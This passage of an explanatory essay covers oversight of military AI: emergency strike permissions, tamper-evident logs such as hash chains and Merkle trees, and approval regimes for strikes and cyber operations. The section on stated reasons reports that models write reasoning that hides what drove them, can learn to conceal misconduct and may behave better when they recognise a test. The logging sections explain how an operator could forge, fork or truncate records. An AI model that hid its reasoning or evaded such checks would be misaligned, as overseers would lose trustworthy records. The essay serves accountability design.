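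The designers would also have to stop the minister from signing a new permission every third day. The system could reject a second emergency permission against the same country until the outside body had ruled on the first. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026) describes similar changes to the existing law that Tess Bridgeman, a deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council under Obama, suggested to congressional staff. She would greatly shorten the 60-day limit, define "hostilities", strengthen the cutoff of funds and specify who may sue.

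The use of AI is a good reason to set a short deadline for seeking approval. A system that carried out 40 strikes a day would complete 2,400 before a 60-day deadline and 120 before a 72-hour one. A limit on the number of strikes would take effect sooner than either deadline.

Even the shorter deadline would not have prevented the strike on the radar station. The minister gave his order at 21:14, and the neighbour's navy was returning fire by 23:20, almost three days before the permission would have expired. To prevent that strike, the emergency permission would have to exclude it. It might let the minister jam the radar or reposition his forces at once, but require consent before a first strike on foreign soil.

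Because the government would also own the computers, it could reset the clock, replace the committee's key or install a copy of the software that lacks the check. A tamper-evident record might at least reveal this later. The minister could send human pilots instead, though he would have to find pilots willing to go.

The deadline also creates military dangers. An enemy who knew when a permission expired could attack an hour later, or jam the message that renewed it. If troops were already ashore, suddenly stopping the system could get them killed, so it would need something like the War Powers Resolution's extra 30 days, in which it could cover a withdrawal but not advance. A minister who expected a refusal might also try to destroy every target on his list before the 72 hours ended.

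The hardest problem is that an unlawful strike can provoke the neighbour into retaliating, which then serves as an excuse for the strike. By the time the committee meets, the country really is under attack, and the committee may have to let the system keep fighting. The minister will call that approval of what he did on the first night. The committee could undercut his claim by voting on the first strike separately, so that it could condemn his order and still defend the coast.

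## Whether the record can be trusted

The ministry that orders a strike usually owns the computers that log it, so its engineers can edit any entry. Whether an outsider can detect the edit depends on the log's design and on who holds the checkpoints.

### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length, and the same data always gives the same number. A toy version that can be worked out on paper shows how a log uses it. In this example, the log of the invented radar strike has three one-word entries: STRIKE for the minister's order, OBJECT for the AI's objection and PROCEED for the override.

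The hash of an entry starts from the hash of the entry before it, or from 0 for the first. Each letter has a value, with A as 1, B as 2 and so on. For each letter in order, the calculation multiplies the running number by 7, adds the letter's value and keeps the last three digits. STRIKE, the first entry, gives 19, 153, 089, 632, 435 and finally 050. OBJECT starts from 050 and ends at 073, and PROCEED starts from 073 and ends at 877.

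| | Honest log | Entry 2 altered | Later hashes recomputed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | STRIKE, 050 | STRIKE, 050 | STRIKE, 050 |
| Entry 2 | OBJECT, 073 | ASSENT, 073 | ASSENT, 756 |
| Entry 3 | PROCEED, 877 | PROCEED, 877 | PROCEED, 746 |
| Result of checking | Every hash matches | Entry 2 fails | Every hash matches |

Suppose somebody at the ministry changes OBJECT to ASSENT, so that the AI seems to have agreed. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 756 for that entry, but the log still has 073. If the forger changes 073 to 756, entry 3 no longer matches, because PROCEED gives 746 when it starts from 756. The forger therefore has to recompute every hash from the changed entry onward. Someone who holds the whole log can do this easily, and the last column of the table shows the result, a false log in which every hash is correct.

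If a parliamentary clerk wrote down the checkpoint, 877, on the night of the strike, she can detect the forgery without reading any entries, because the ministry's chain now ends in 746. But a checkpoint protects only the entries made before she received it. If the ministry sends her one a day, at midnight, it has more than two and a half hours to rewrite an objection entered at 21:19.

The toy function is easy to cheat because it has only 1,000 possible results, so a forger could try different words until one gave 073. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible results. Nobody has published two inputs that give the same SHA-256 result.

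Some systems also mix a secret key into every hash, so that a person without the key cannot rebuild the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that software detected all 500 attempts to tamper with such a log by changing, deleting, reordering or forging entries. The result assumes that the attacker does not have the key, but a ministry that runs its own log has it. None of the attempts involved only cutting entries off the end, which would leave the rest of the chain intact. An outsider needs a checkpoint made after those entries were written to detect that they are missing.

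### Proving one entry without showing the rest

A long chain is awkward to inspect because, to show that an old entry belongs to it, the ministry has to supply data for every later entry up to the latest checkpoint. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes each pair of results, and keeps pairing until one hash is left. Engineers call that last hash the root and use it as the checkpoint. In the table, H(3–4) is the hash that covers entries 3 and 4.

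| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H(1–8) |
| Halves | H(1–4), H(5–8) |
| Pairs | H(1–2), H(3–4), H(5–6), H(7–8) |
| Single entries | H(1), H(2), H(3), H(4), H(5), H(6), H(7), H(8) |

Suppose a judge already holds the root and wants to check entry 3. The ministry gives her the entry and three hashes: H(4), H(1–2) and H(5–8). She hashes the entry herself and combines the result with H(4) to get H(3–4). She combines that with H(1–2) to get H(1–4), then combines H(1–4) with H(5–8) to get a root. If it matches the root she holds, entry 3 was in the log in exactly that form and place. This check, called an inclusion proof, does not show her the text of any other entry.

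Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs a proof of about 20 hashes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a log of this kind and tested it on 80 million events. A proof for a randomly chosen event took about 3 KB, compared with perhaps 800 MB for a hash chain. For military records, keeping other entries secret may matter more than the smaller proof. A court hearing a case about one strike can check that entry without seeing the records of the rest of the war.

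A consistency proof shows that a later log still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose the judge received a root when the log had six entries and another when it had eight. In a common layout, the earlier root is the combination of H(1–4) and H(5–6). The ministry gives her those two hashes and H(7–8). She combines H(1–4) with H(5–6) and checks the result against the earlier root. She then combines H(5–6) with H(7–8) to get H(5–8), combines H(1–4) with that, and checks the result against the later root. If somebody had altered entry 2 between the two roots, H(1–4) would have changed, and no set of hashes would fit both. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that outsiders need such a test because whoever runs a log might benefit from entering something today and removing it tomorrow.

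Because a committee may not know which entries to ask for, Crosby and Wallach let the tree carry labels. If an entry is an override, the software marks it and every hash above it, and includes the marks in the hashes. The committee can then ask for all the overrides and get a list with a proof that the branches left out contain none. The same method can find every entry with a value above some number, such as strikes with more than ten predicted deaths. The method relies on somebody labelling each entry correctly when it goes in, so an override logged as a routine message will not appear on the list.

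Somebody also has to check the record. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor, and they point out that whoever runs the log can safely tamper with anything he knows nobody will audit. A committee that files the checkpoints it receives but never asks for a proof gets no protection from them.

### One log for the committee and another for the court

A dishonest ministry could keep two logs of the same night. It might show a court the true one, in which the AI objects, because the court already has the satellite images. The committee, which has no images, would get a false one in which the AI agrees. Each log has its own root and passes every test described so far, so a reviewer who sees only one will find nothing wrong.

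The reviewers can catch this by comparing checkpoints. In the toy example, the court would hold 877 and the committee 746, so comparing them would expose the ministry. If their checkpoints come from different times, they can demand a consistency proof, which the ministry cannot produce for two conflicting logs. Crosby and Wallach suggest that everyone who receives a checkpoint pass it on to the auditors, or that the log's operator publish each one where everybody sees the same number.

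Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a prototype recorder for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps. They split a log into two versions at ten points. Neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree revealed any of the splits. When the recorder had also posted its checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, comparing the logs with those checkpoints revealed all ten.

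### When someone else takes over the computers

An honest ministry may later lose control of its log to hackers, or to a new leader who wants to change past entries. In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a way to protect entries made before the takeover. The logging computer and a trusted outsider start with the same secret key. The computer uses the key to seal the first entry, hashes the key to make a new one, and erases the old one. It repeats this for every entry.

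Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, so someone who seizes the computer after entry 500 will find the key for entry 501 but cannot work out the earlier keys or forge the earlier seals. The outsider, who has the first key, can regenerate all the others and check every seal, but in this version he could also forge entries. Later designs, called key-evolving signatures, remove that problem. The computer's private key keeps changing, while a single public key can check all the signatures but cannot make them.

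These methods would suit a drone that an enemy might capture, or a government that fears a coup. They are much weaker against a ministry that is dishonest from the start, because it can keep a copy of the first key. Crosby and Wallach prefer to assume that the log's operator is never trustworthy. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that nothing a captured computer writes after the takeover should be trusted.

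### Checking records that stay secret

A government cannot publish its military orders, and the public may not believe a committee that says it has checked them in private. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) addresses a similar problem in American criminal investigations. Judges order companies to hand over people's emails and other data, and often keep the orders secret so that suspects do not find out. Many orders then stay secret because the courts forget about them. Some officials also abuse the system. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

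In Frankle and colleagues' design, judges, investigators and companies all post entries to a public ledger that nobody can edit. When a judge signs an order, she posts a commitment, which in their prototype is a hash of the order and a long random number she keeps secret. If the hash covered only the order, a suspect could hash likely orders naming him until one matched. The public sees that an order exists and when its secrecy is due to end. On that date the judge releases the text and the random number, and anyone can hash them to confirm that she has not changed the order.

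The investigators post a commitment to the request they sent to the company, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling her which is red. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and you say whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would have only about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row, so 20 right answers convince her without revealing which ball is red.

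The proofs in Frankle and colleagues' system use much heavier mathematics and need no back-and-forth. Investigators can prove that the email address hidden in their request is the one hidden in the judge's order. If pointing to a particular order would reveal too much, they can instead prove that the address matches one of 1,000 recent orders, without saying which. Each proof was 287 bytes, took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make, and took at most about a third of a second to check. Anyone who kept the random data used to create the system's keys could forge proofs of false statements. To prevent this, Frankle and colleagues would have several institutions create the keys together, which works as long as at least one of them is honest.

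The courts can also publish totals without revealing any judge's figure. Suppose two judges have issued 7 and 4 orders, and three courts will add them up, keeping only the last two digits of every sum. The first judge splits 7 into 52, 81 and 74, which add up to 207. The second splits 4 into 13, 60 and 31, which add up to 104. Each court receives one number from each judge and adds the two, which gives 65, 41 and 05. Those results add up to 111, so the total is 11. No court can work out either judge's figure from the numbers it received. In the real design, each judge sends shares to the twelve regional appeal courts, and the figures stay private as long as one of the twelve is honest. A test with 1,000 simulated judges took less than 20 seconds.

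Frankle and colleagues suggest using the same methods for the FISA court, and a defence ministry could use them too. It could post a commitment to every order, objection and override, prove that each strike matched an approval, and publish the number of overrides without revealing which command made them. It would have to post at regular intervals, even when nothing had happened, because a sudden entry at 21:14 might alert the neighbour.

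A zero-knowledge proof can only compare one document with another. It might show that the minister had claimed self-defence in the proper form, but not that an enemy fleet was coming. The ledger also depends on people posting to it. If investigators leave out a request, the company that received it can tell the judge. If both stay silent, the ledger has no record of the request, and the designers rely on a judge to notice the omission when the data turns up as evidence in a trial. Neither an air strike nor a covert cyber operation is likely to come before a judge. The victims of an air strike will notice it, but a covert cyber operation may have no witness outside the agency that ran it.

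### What never reached the log

The methods described so far protect a log's integrity but cannot ensure its completeness, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows in a short proof. The proof compares two versions of the same month. In the first, an AI system sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it also sends a third email without approval and does not log it. The log is identical in both versions, including every signature and checkpoint, so a reviewer who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both. If she says the system followed the approval rule, she is wrong about the second version, and if she says it broke the rule, she is wrong about the first. She can conclude only that the log does not show whether the system followed the rule.

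Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its AI sends to outsiders. The AI's log is signed and chained, passes every check, and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which a different team runs, delivered four. This mismatch doesn't prove the AI sent the fourth, since a person may have used the same account. For another email, the AI's own screen recorded that a user had clicked to confirm, but the separate server that issues permissions had no record of one. Zhao counts that as a violation. By the same reasoning, a minister's approval or override is better evidence if a system other than the AI stores his signature.

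One well-documented strike without approval disproves a claim that every strike was approved, provided the list of approvals is complete. To confirm the claim, reviewers need an independent record that would have captured any strike, so a strike log with gaps can help to convict a minister but cannot show that he complied.

Zhao cites an experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) in which software was made to falsify its own log. The experiment used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. Each agent has a harness, the ordinary software that passes messages between the AI model and its tools and also writes the log. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify the log as it wrote it. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its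 check in all 28 runs because each log was already false when it was hashed. Likewise, in the toy example, if the ministry had entered ASSENT at 21:19, the clerk's checkpoint would have been 746 from the start.

A second log, which the harness could not reach, exposed all 28 lies. Dai and colleagues placed recorders at the two points a harness cannot avoid. One copied everything that passed between the harness and the model, and the other noted every program the harness started and every file it changed. Software then compared this outside log with the harness's own. Anything found only in the outside log was an omission, and anything found only in the harness's log was an invention or a rewrite.

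In a harder test, the researchers fixed the rules of comparison before the runs began and used a model from a different company. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. It reported problems in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, and those logs really were missing some of the model's messages, because the harness, a widely used program called SWE-agent, discards certain replies without recording them. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 systems for running agents and found none that keeps a log outsiders can check without trusting the system itself.

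Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second log. Dai and colleagues altered logs with some skill and gave them to human readers in groups of three. The majority in each group noticed 37 per cent of the changes on average, while the best AI reader noticed about half.

One of their tests is particularly relevant to a government that wants its AI to agree. The researchers changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result. The recorder on the model's side logged the false result the model received. The recorder on the computer's side logged the real result, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. A ministry could deceive a planning system in the same way by feeding it an invented report of an approaching fleet. The log would then contain the report and the AI's reasonable response to it. To discover the deception,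 reviewers would need a copy of the intelligence from the agency that collected it.

Someone also has to keep the second log honestly. Dai and colleagues compared theirs with the copies held by the company that supplied the model, and all 708 exchanges matched. A government that runs a model on its own classified network has no such outside copy, but it does have other records that the AI's operators do not write, such as the stock count at the missile depot, air-defence radar tracks and the traffic logs of whoever runs the satellite link. A missile missing from the depot with no matching entry would be the equivalent of Zhao's fourth email. A cyberattack would not change the stock count, so reviewers would have to rely on network records. Dai and colleagues tested only coding jobs of up to seven minutes, and matching the records of a military campaign would be much messier.

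A record can be incomplete even when nobody is cheating. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes another new recorder, which captured every expected call to a model or to the main kind of tool, but only about 65 per cent of all the evidence that the test scenarios should have produced, because it does not yet record some types of event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

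### What recording costs

Recording events takes little storage and would not delay an interceptor, so neither storage nor speed is a good excuse for not doing it. Agent Flight Recorder typically takes 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes to log an event, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The protection against tampering therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the paper's abstract presents the totals as the overhead. A system that logged a million events a day would fill about half a gigabyte a day. About one event in a hundred takes some 30 milliseconds because the software is preparing a signed checkpoint, but it could do that in the background.

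The recorder stores much of what the sample entry for the radar strike contained, including the proposed action, the rules checked, the human approval, the command that ran and its effect. Most of the tests used simulated work on a single computer, and only 38 events came from real coding agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues also edited and deleted entries at ten places in a log of 10,000. This confirmed that a plain hash chain misses changes to the last entry, because no later hash depends on it. They could detect those changes after adding a Merkle tree.

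With one event a second and a checkpoint every 100 events, someone who took over the computer could rewrite up to 100 seconds of the record. Posting the checkpoints would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap blockchain, or nearly $6,900 on the main Ethereum network, at the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed. A ministry that answers to a parliamentary committee can send the checkpoints to the committee and doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that an outside log or time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already agree on whom to trust. A blockchain makes more sense for two hostile countries that dispute an incident and have no third party they both trust.

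Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals, and an action that bypasses the recorder will not appear in the log. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove to an outsider that the recorder was running its published code, which would make a bypass harder. They also chose not to record the model's written reasoning, because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and ownership problems, and suppliers' contracts may forbid it. A ministry that wanted to record the AI's objections would have to add a field for them.

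### Whether the AI's stated reason was its real one

Even a perfect log proves only what the AI wrote. In the radar example, the system wrote at 21:19 that the evidence did not show an imminent attack, but the log cannot prove that this was why it objected. NovaFabric is designed to record what an agent did and leaves the model's internal reasoning out of scope.

Experiments give reviewers good reason to be careful with a language model's written reasoning. Researchers have put hints in test questions and seen models change their answers to match, then write out an argument that never mentions the hint. Written reasoning still has some value. It tends to be more informative when a problem is too hard to solve without working through the steps, and researchers have caught models describing misconduct in plain words. But training a model not to write such things can teach it to hide its misconduct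 rather than stop misbehaving.

This matters less if the committee only wants to know whether the minister had a warning. He had the objection on his screen, and he could check the facts in it (14 ships at sea, matching an exercise announced in May) whatever had caused the system to write it. Engineers who want to know why the system objected, or whether it would object again, have more reason to care. Running the order again with one fact changed would give them better evidence than the system's own explanation, but they would need many runs because a model can give different answers to the same question. Replaying the stored answers avoids that variation, but it cannot show what the system would have done with different facts. Replay is also hard to get working. In NovaFabric's tests, only two of ten jobs that used tools could finish one.

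An AI's failure to object is harder to interpret than an objection. The system may have lacked the facts it needed, as the head of South Korea's drone unit apparently did, or engineers may have adjusted it to object less often. A minister may still argue that his order must have looked lawful because the AI did not object. Reviewers could test the exact version recorded in the log by giving it orders they know to be unlawful, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it did when it received the minister's order.

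False alarms also weaken real warnings. In the earlier example, an invented government gives 1,000 orders, five of them unlawful. Suppose its AI objects to four of those five and to 5 per cent of the 995 lawful orders, or about 50. Only four of its roughly 54 objections are correct, about one in 14. A minister who has overridden dozens of mistaken objections can plausibly excuse overriding a correct one, unless that objection contained a fact he could have checked in a minute.

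## Whether approval can be both quick and careful

Prior approval can stop a strike, which even a complete and accurate record cannot do. Its critics say that it delays urgent action, and also that an approver in a hurry will sign anything. Speeding up approval, the usual remedy for delay, makes careless approval more likely. Speed and care conflict more when a decision cannot wait long.

| Time available | Examples | Who could approve | How unlawful escalation might arise |
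|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Shooting down a missile or a shell | Nobody at the time, so consent has to come in advance | The system mistakes an airliner for an attacker |
| Minutes to hours | Striking a moving vehicle, expelling a hacker from a network | A duty officer, or a lawyer or judge on call | The state answers an attack that somebody else made, or that never happened |
| Days or more | Opening a bombing campaign, sending drones over a rival's capital | A legislature, a court or a cabinet | The government wants a war or a provocation |

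Deliberate escalation belongs mostly in the last row, because whoever starts a fight usually chooses the date. South Korea's defence minister had weeks to reconsider the Pyongyang flights. Japanese officers plotted for months before blowing up a stretch of railway near Mukden in 1931 to give Japan an excuse to occupy Manchuria. These are famous cases rather than a representative sample, but the reasoning is fairly general, since a state that plans to strike first has plenty of time, unlike one that is about to be attacked.

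The middle row is harder, because leaders can feel rushed when they are not. On 4 August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats, two days after a real one. Within hours the commander of the patrol, Captain John Herrick, warned that weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and suggested a complete evaluation before further action. His later messages were less doubtful, and President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that day. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, concluded in a study declassified in 2005 that the second attack never happened. Waiting another day would have done the United States little harm, since the air strikes were a reprisal and did not protect the ships.

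Some decisions in the first row also follow from slower ones. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The captain had only a few minutes to decide, too little time to convene a committee, and sailors told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship when the ship's own data showed it climbing. But he had already entered Iranian waters while fighting Iranian gunboats, and a rule requiring consent before a ship entered those waters might have prevented the disaster.

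At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses described AI cutting targeting decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes and warned that human approval alone may not amount to control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). But software can help staff find a target faster without reducing how long the state can wait before striking it, as with a radar station that will still be there the next day.

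### Consent given in advance

Approval can be both quick and careful when it is given in advance, as navies have done for decades with automated air defences. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without further orders once the crew has switched it to automatic. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* calls automated air defences the closest existing comparison to AI targeting, but points out that they work only within a narrow range of conditions that a human has set beforehand. Officers and engineers can spend years on those conditions, and nobody has to ask for approval again when a missile arrives.

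The Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles, can still make mistakes. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack on the battleship USS Missouri, the Phalanx on a nearby frigate fired at chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse missiles. Four of its rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody died.

President Dwight Eisenhower gave a far more dangerous standing approval in 1956. Soviet bombers might have reached American cities before anyone could contact him, so he authorised air defence commanders to fire nuclear weapons at attacking aircraft without asking. The authority sensibly covered only the United States and its approaches, so a commander could hardly use it to start a war abroad. But Eisenhower then let senior commanders elsewhere retaliate with nuclear weapons in some circumstances if they could not contact him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy,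 the new national security adviser, warned President John F. Kennedy that a subordinate cut off from Washington could begin a nuclear war on his own initiative. Versions of the arrangement nevertheless lasted into Lyndon Johnson's presidency. According to *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022), experts now generally regard such delegation as a bad idea.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes how a false alarm nearly launched nuclear-armed aircraft during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors carrying nuclear rockets. An officer drove on to the runway to stop them. The pilots would still have needed to find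 a target, but they had been told to expect no drills and so had reason to think the alarm was real.

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for Modern War Institute, would extend the logic of advance consent to most targeting. A soldier who sees a white van that might contain a bomb has to weigh the risk of missing a threat against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro argues that commanders should settle that trade-off when they design the system, because a tired operator with seconds to decide is the worst person to make it. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing each target.

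Santoro is persuasive about the first row. But his case assumes that the operator knows no more than the machine, and an operator with an hour to spare may be able to find out more. For example, an ambassador can telephone the neighbour's foreign ministry and learn that the ships at sea are on exercise. Santoro is also writing about honest mistakes, and a minister could still use a perfectly calibrated system to fight an unlawful war.

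A safe standing approval therefore has to be narrow enough that neither an enemy nor a minister could easily exploit it. It could cover objects already heading for the state's own territory or forces, allow only enough force to stop them, and expire unless somebody renews it. An approval that covered "threats to national security" would be far too broad.

### American cyber operations before and after 2018

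The United States sharply loosened its approval rules for military hacking in 2018, which allows a rough comparison between tight and loose approval. Under President Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20, of 2012, an offensive cyber operation needed consensus among departments including Defense and State. The text, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or retaliation. Although this system was slow, it let the defence secretary act without waiting for the president against an imminent threat or an attack already under way.

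Critics of the approval process thought it hardly worked at all. Senator Mike Rounds said that it had "virtually paralyzed" offensive operations outside armed conflict, according to C4ISRNET's *It's a new era for cyber operations, but questions remain* (2018). C4ISRNET's *New authorities mean lots of new missions at Cyber Command* (2019) quotes an unnamed defence official who told reporters that he could count the operations of the previous eight to ten years on "less than two fingers".

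That number is hard to believe. Chesney (2019), in *CYBERCOM's Out-of-Network Operations*, noted that Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, had taken an active part in the armed conflict with the Islamic State under the old rules. He suggested that the official might have counted that whole campaign as one approval, or left out operations that supported existing wars. Either way, few operations outside a war seem to have been approved.

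In August 2018 President Donald Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which lets the president delegate defined powers to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. A White House official called the new process much quicker and claimed "operational success", according to CyberScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. A general at Cyber Command said the new process still required close coordination with other agencies, though Chesney wondered whether those agencies had lost some of their power to block a plan.

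The pace has risen since then. Cyber Command carried out more than 6,000 operations in 2024, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says* (2025), and over 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). That is about 22 a day. But the director did not say what he was counting, and some of the command's work is defensive visits to allies who have invited it. The command also grew, gained experience and received new powers from Congress in 2018, so comparing 8,000 with "less than two fingers" can't show how much the memorandum changed.

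Even less is public about whether operations under the 2018 rules caused harm. The Cipher Brief published a mock memo to the president warning that without strict conditions, the Pentagon "might just drag you into more unwanted fights". SecurityWeek reported that General Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command, answered such worries by saying the more active approach could penalize enemies while "responsibly managing escalation", and that inaction had risks too. There is no public evidence that an operation under the 2018 rules started an armed conflict by itself. That is mildly reassuring, but the public has no list of the operations, the objections or the near misses.

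Congress learns more, but after the event. Under section 395 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the defence secretary must send the defence committees written notice of a "sensitive" cyber operation within 48 hours. Congress passed that rule in December 2017, eight months before the memorandum, so it was not made in exchange for delegation. An operation counts as sensitive if it targets a terrorist group or a country with which the United States is not openly fighting, and carries at least a medium risk of consequences such as collateral damage, unintended detection or political retaliation. The secretary can also classify other operations as sensitive. Covert actions fall under separate rules, and another section of the U.S. Code requires quarterly briefings on military cyber operations.

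Oddly, the exception for open hostilities means that a cyberattack on Iran would need no notice during an acknowledged war. But if the war ended on 1 May 2026, as Trump told Congress in order to avoid the 60-day limit on it, the notices should have started again.

The approval rule itself was also secret. Congress waited more than 17 months to see the memorandum, according to MeriTalk. After reading it, Representative Jim Langevin said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place. They may well be, but outsiders cannot verify it.

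By May 2022 President Joe Biden's administration was preparing to adjust the rules. Under the existing rules, Lin reported, citing The Washington Post, the Pentagon could override a State Department objection without explaining itself or telling the White House. The planned revision would require the Pentagon to give its reasons to both the State Department and the White House. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* described a "documented dispute resolution process" for operations that worried other agencies. This process resembles the objection and override in the radar example, except that everyone reading the record would work for the president.

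Lin proposes sorting operations by how much they could escalate. Most cyber operations do very little damage and do not need the president's approval. But Lin would require explicit presidential approval for any that could reasonably be expected to affect a rival's control over its nuclear weapons. This test fits well with sorting by time. A state can delegate fast operations with small effects, but it should plan fast ones with huge effects early enough to seek consent.

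Under a presidential memorandum of August 2026 on using private companies against cybercrime, two officials must approve every package of operations in writing before anybody acts, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The government has therefore not ruled out individual approval in cyberspace, though this programme will presumably handle far fewer operations than Cyber Command.

The 2018 change supports the claim that having many approvers slows decisions. But it moved decisions from one part of the executive to another, so it cannot show what an independent approver would have prevented.

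### An experiment with printing paper

Economists have rigorously tested the removal of prior approval, but only for government purchases of items such as stationery. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) worked with the government of Punjab in Pakistan, where an officer who buys pens or printing paper normally needs an auditor's approval before the supplier gets paid. The auditor's main power over the officer is the ability to delay approval by repeatedly asking for more documents.

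Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned about 600 officers to four groups. The first carried on as before. The second received more autonomy, with about $1,000 in cash to spend without prior approval and a checklist limiting the documents the auditor could demand for other purchases. The third could win bonuses worth between half a month's and two months' salary for getting good value. The fourth got both the autonomy and the chance to win bonuses. The cash still went through the ordinary audit after the end of the year, so the experiment removed prior approval for that money but kept later review.

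In a study of some 21,000 purchases of 25 standard items, officers given more autonomy paid about 9 per cent less for the same goods, and they did not buy worse things or more of them. Officers given only bonuses paid about 3 per cent less, a difference that could have been chance.

The results differed greatly between auditors. Bandiera and colleagues treated a high share of purchases approved in the last month of the financial year as a sign that an auditor stalls. Autonomy cut prices by up to 20 per cent where the auditor was slow, but made no difference where he was prompt. Bonuses saved about 6 per cent under prompt auditors and nothing under the slowest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the average result because the researchers had not planned it and slow approval is only a rough sign of a bad auditor.

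A simple model explains the pattern. In the paper's illustrative numbers, a good officer acting alone pays 100 for an item and a corrupt or lazy one pays 123. A good auditor lowers the bad officer's price to 113. A bad auditor raises the price to 135 for the good officer and 138 for the bad one, because suppliers charge for delay or the auditor wants a bribe. If half the officers and half the auditors are bad, the average price is 121.5 with auditors and 111.5 without them. If only one auditor in ten is bad, the average with auditors falls to 109.5, so an approver helps only if he is sufficiently better than the person he checks.

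That lesson also applies to military AI. A defence minister's protégé who has to approve the minister's strikes may add delay and catch nothing, while an independent judge might be worth the wait. But the 9 per cent figure can't be applied to military decisions. An officer who overpays for paper wastes a little money, which an audit can find and perhaps recover, whereas misused military AI could start a war. An average price also doesn't measure the risk of rare disasters. Even if a government made 999 of 1,000 decisions faster and better without an approver, the remaining one could be a disaster. And although delay was pure waste in Punjab, an approver who keeps drones on the ground until a provocation would no longer serve its purpose is doing her job.

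### What approval rates hide

Approvers can stop or change a bad request without refusing it, though critics call them a rubber stamp if they almost always say yes. From 1979 to 2012 the US surveillance court refused 11 of about 33,900 applications, or one in 3,000. But government lawyers submit drafts first, and they can correct or withdraw one when the court's staff raise doubts. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, told senators in 2013 that 24.4 per cent of the matters it received over three months had changed substantively after the court's questions.

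A high approval rate could therefore mean that the applicants are careful, that the judges are lax, or both. To tell which, somebody has to go back to the files and check whether what the judges read was true.

The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. Judges had approved the initial application and three renewals. In December 2019 the inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions across the four. For instance, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency and had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page's relationship with the agency. The inspector general found no documents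 or testimony showing that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the wiretap, but he considered the explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department has since conceded that at least the last two orders lacked a sufficient basis.

Page's case was unusually political, so the inspector general then looked at 29 other applications. For four of them, the FBI could not produce the file meant to support the facts in the application. He found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25, an average of about 20 in each. The department later judged that very few of these mattered to the outcome, so sloppiness seems to have been common but serious failures rarer.

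This happened because the judges heard only one side, not because they were rushed. A judge cannot ask about a fact she doesn't know exists. More time would have helped only if the judges had used it to see the underlying documents or to hear from someone arguing against the wiretap.

An AI system could improve on this if it sent its assessment directly to the approver. In the radar case, a judge would then see both the minister's claim and the system's assessment that an attack was doubtful, though she would still depend on what the ministry had given the system.

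### Twenty seconds for a target

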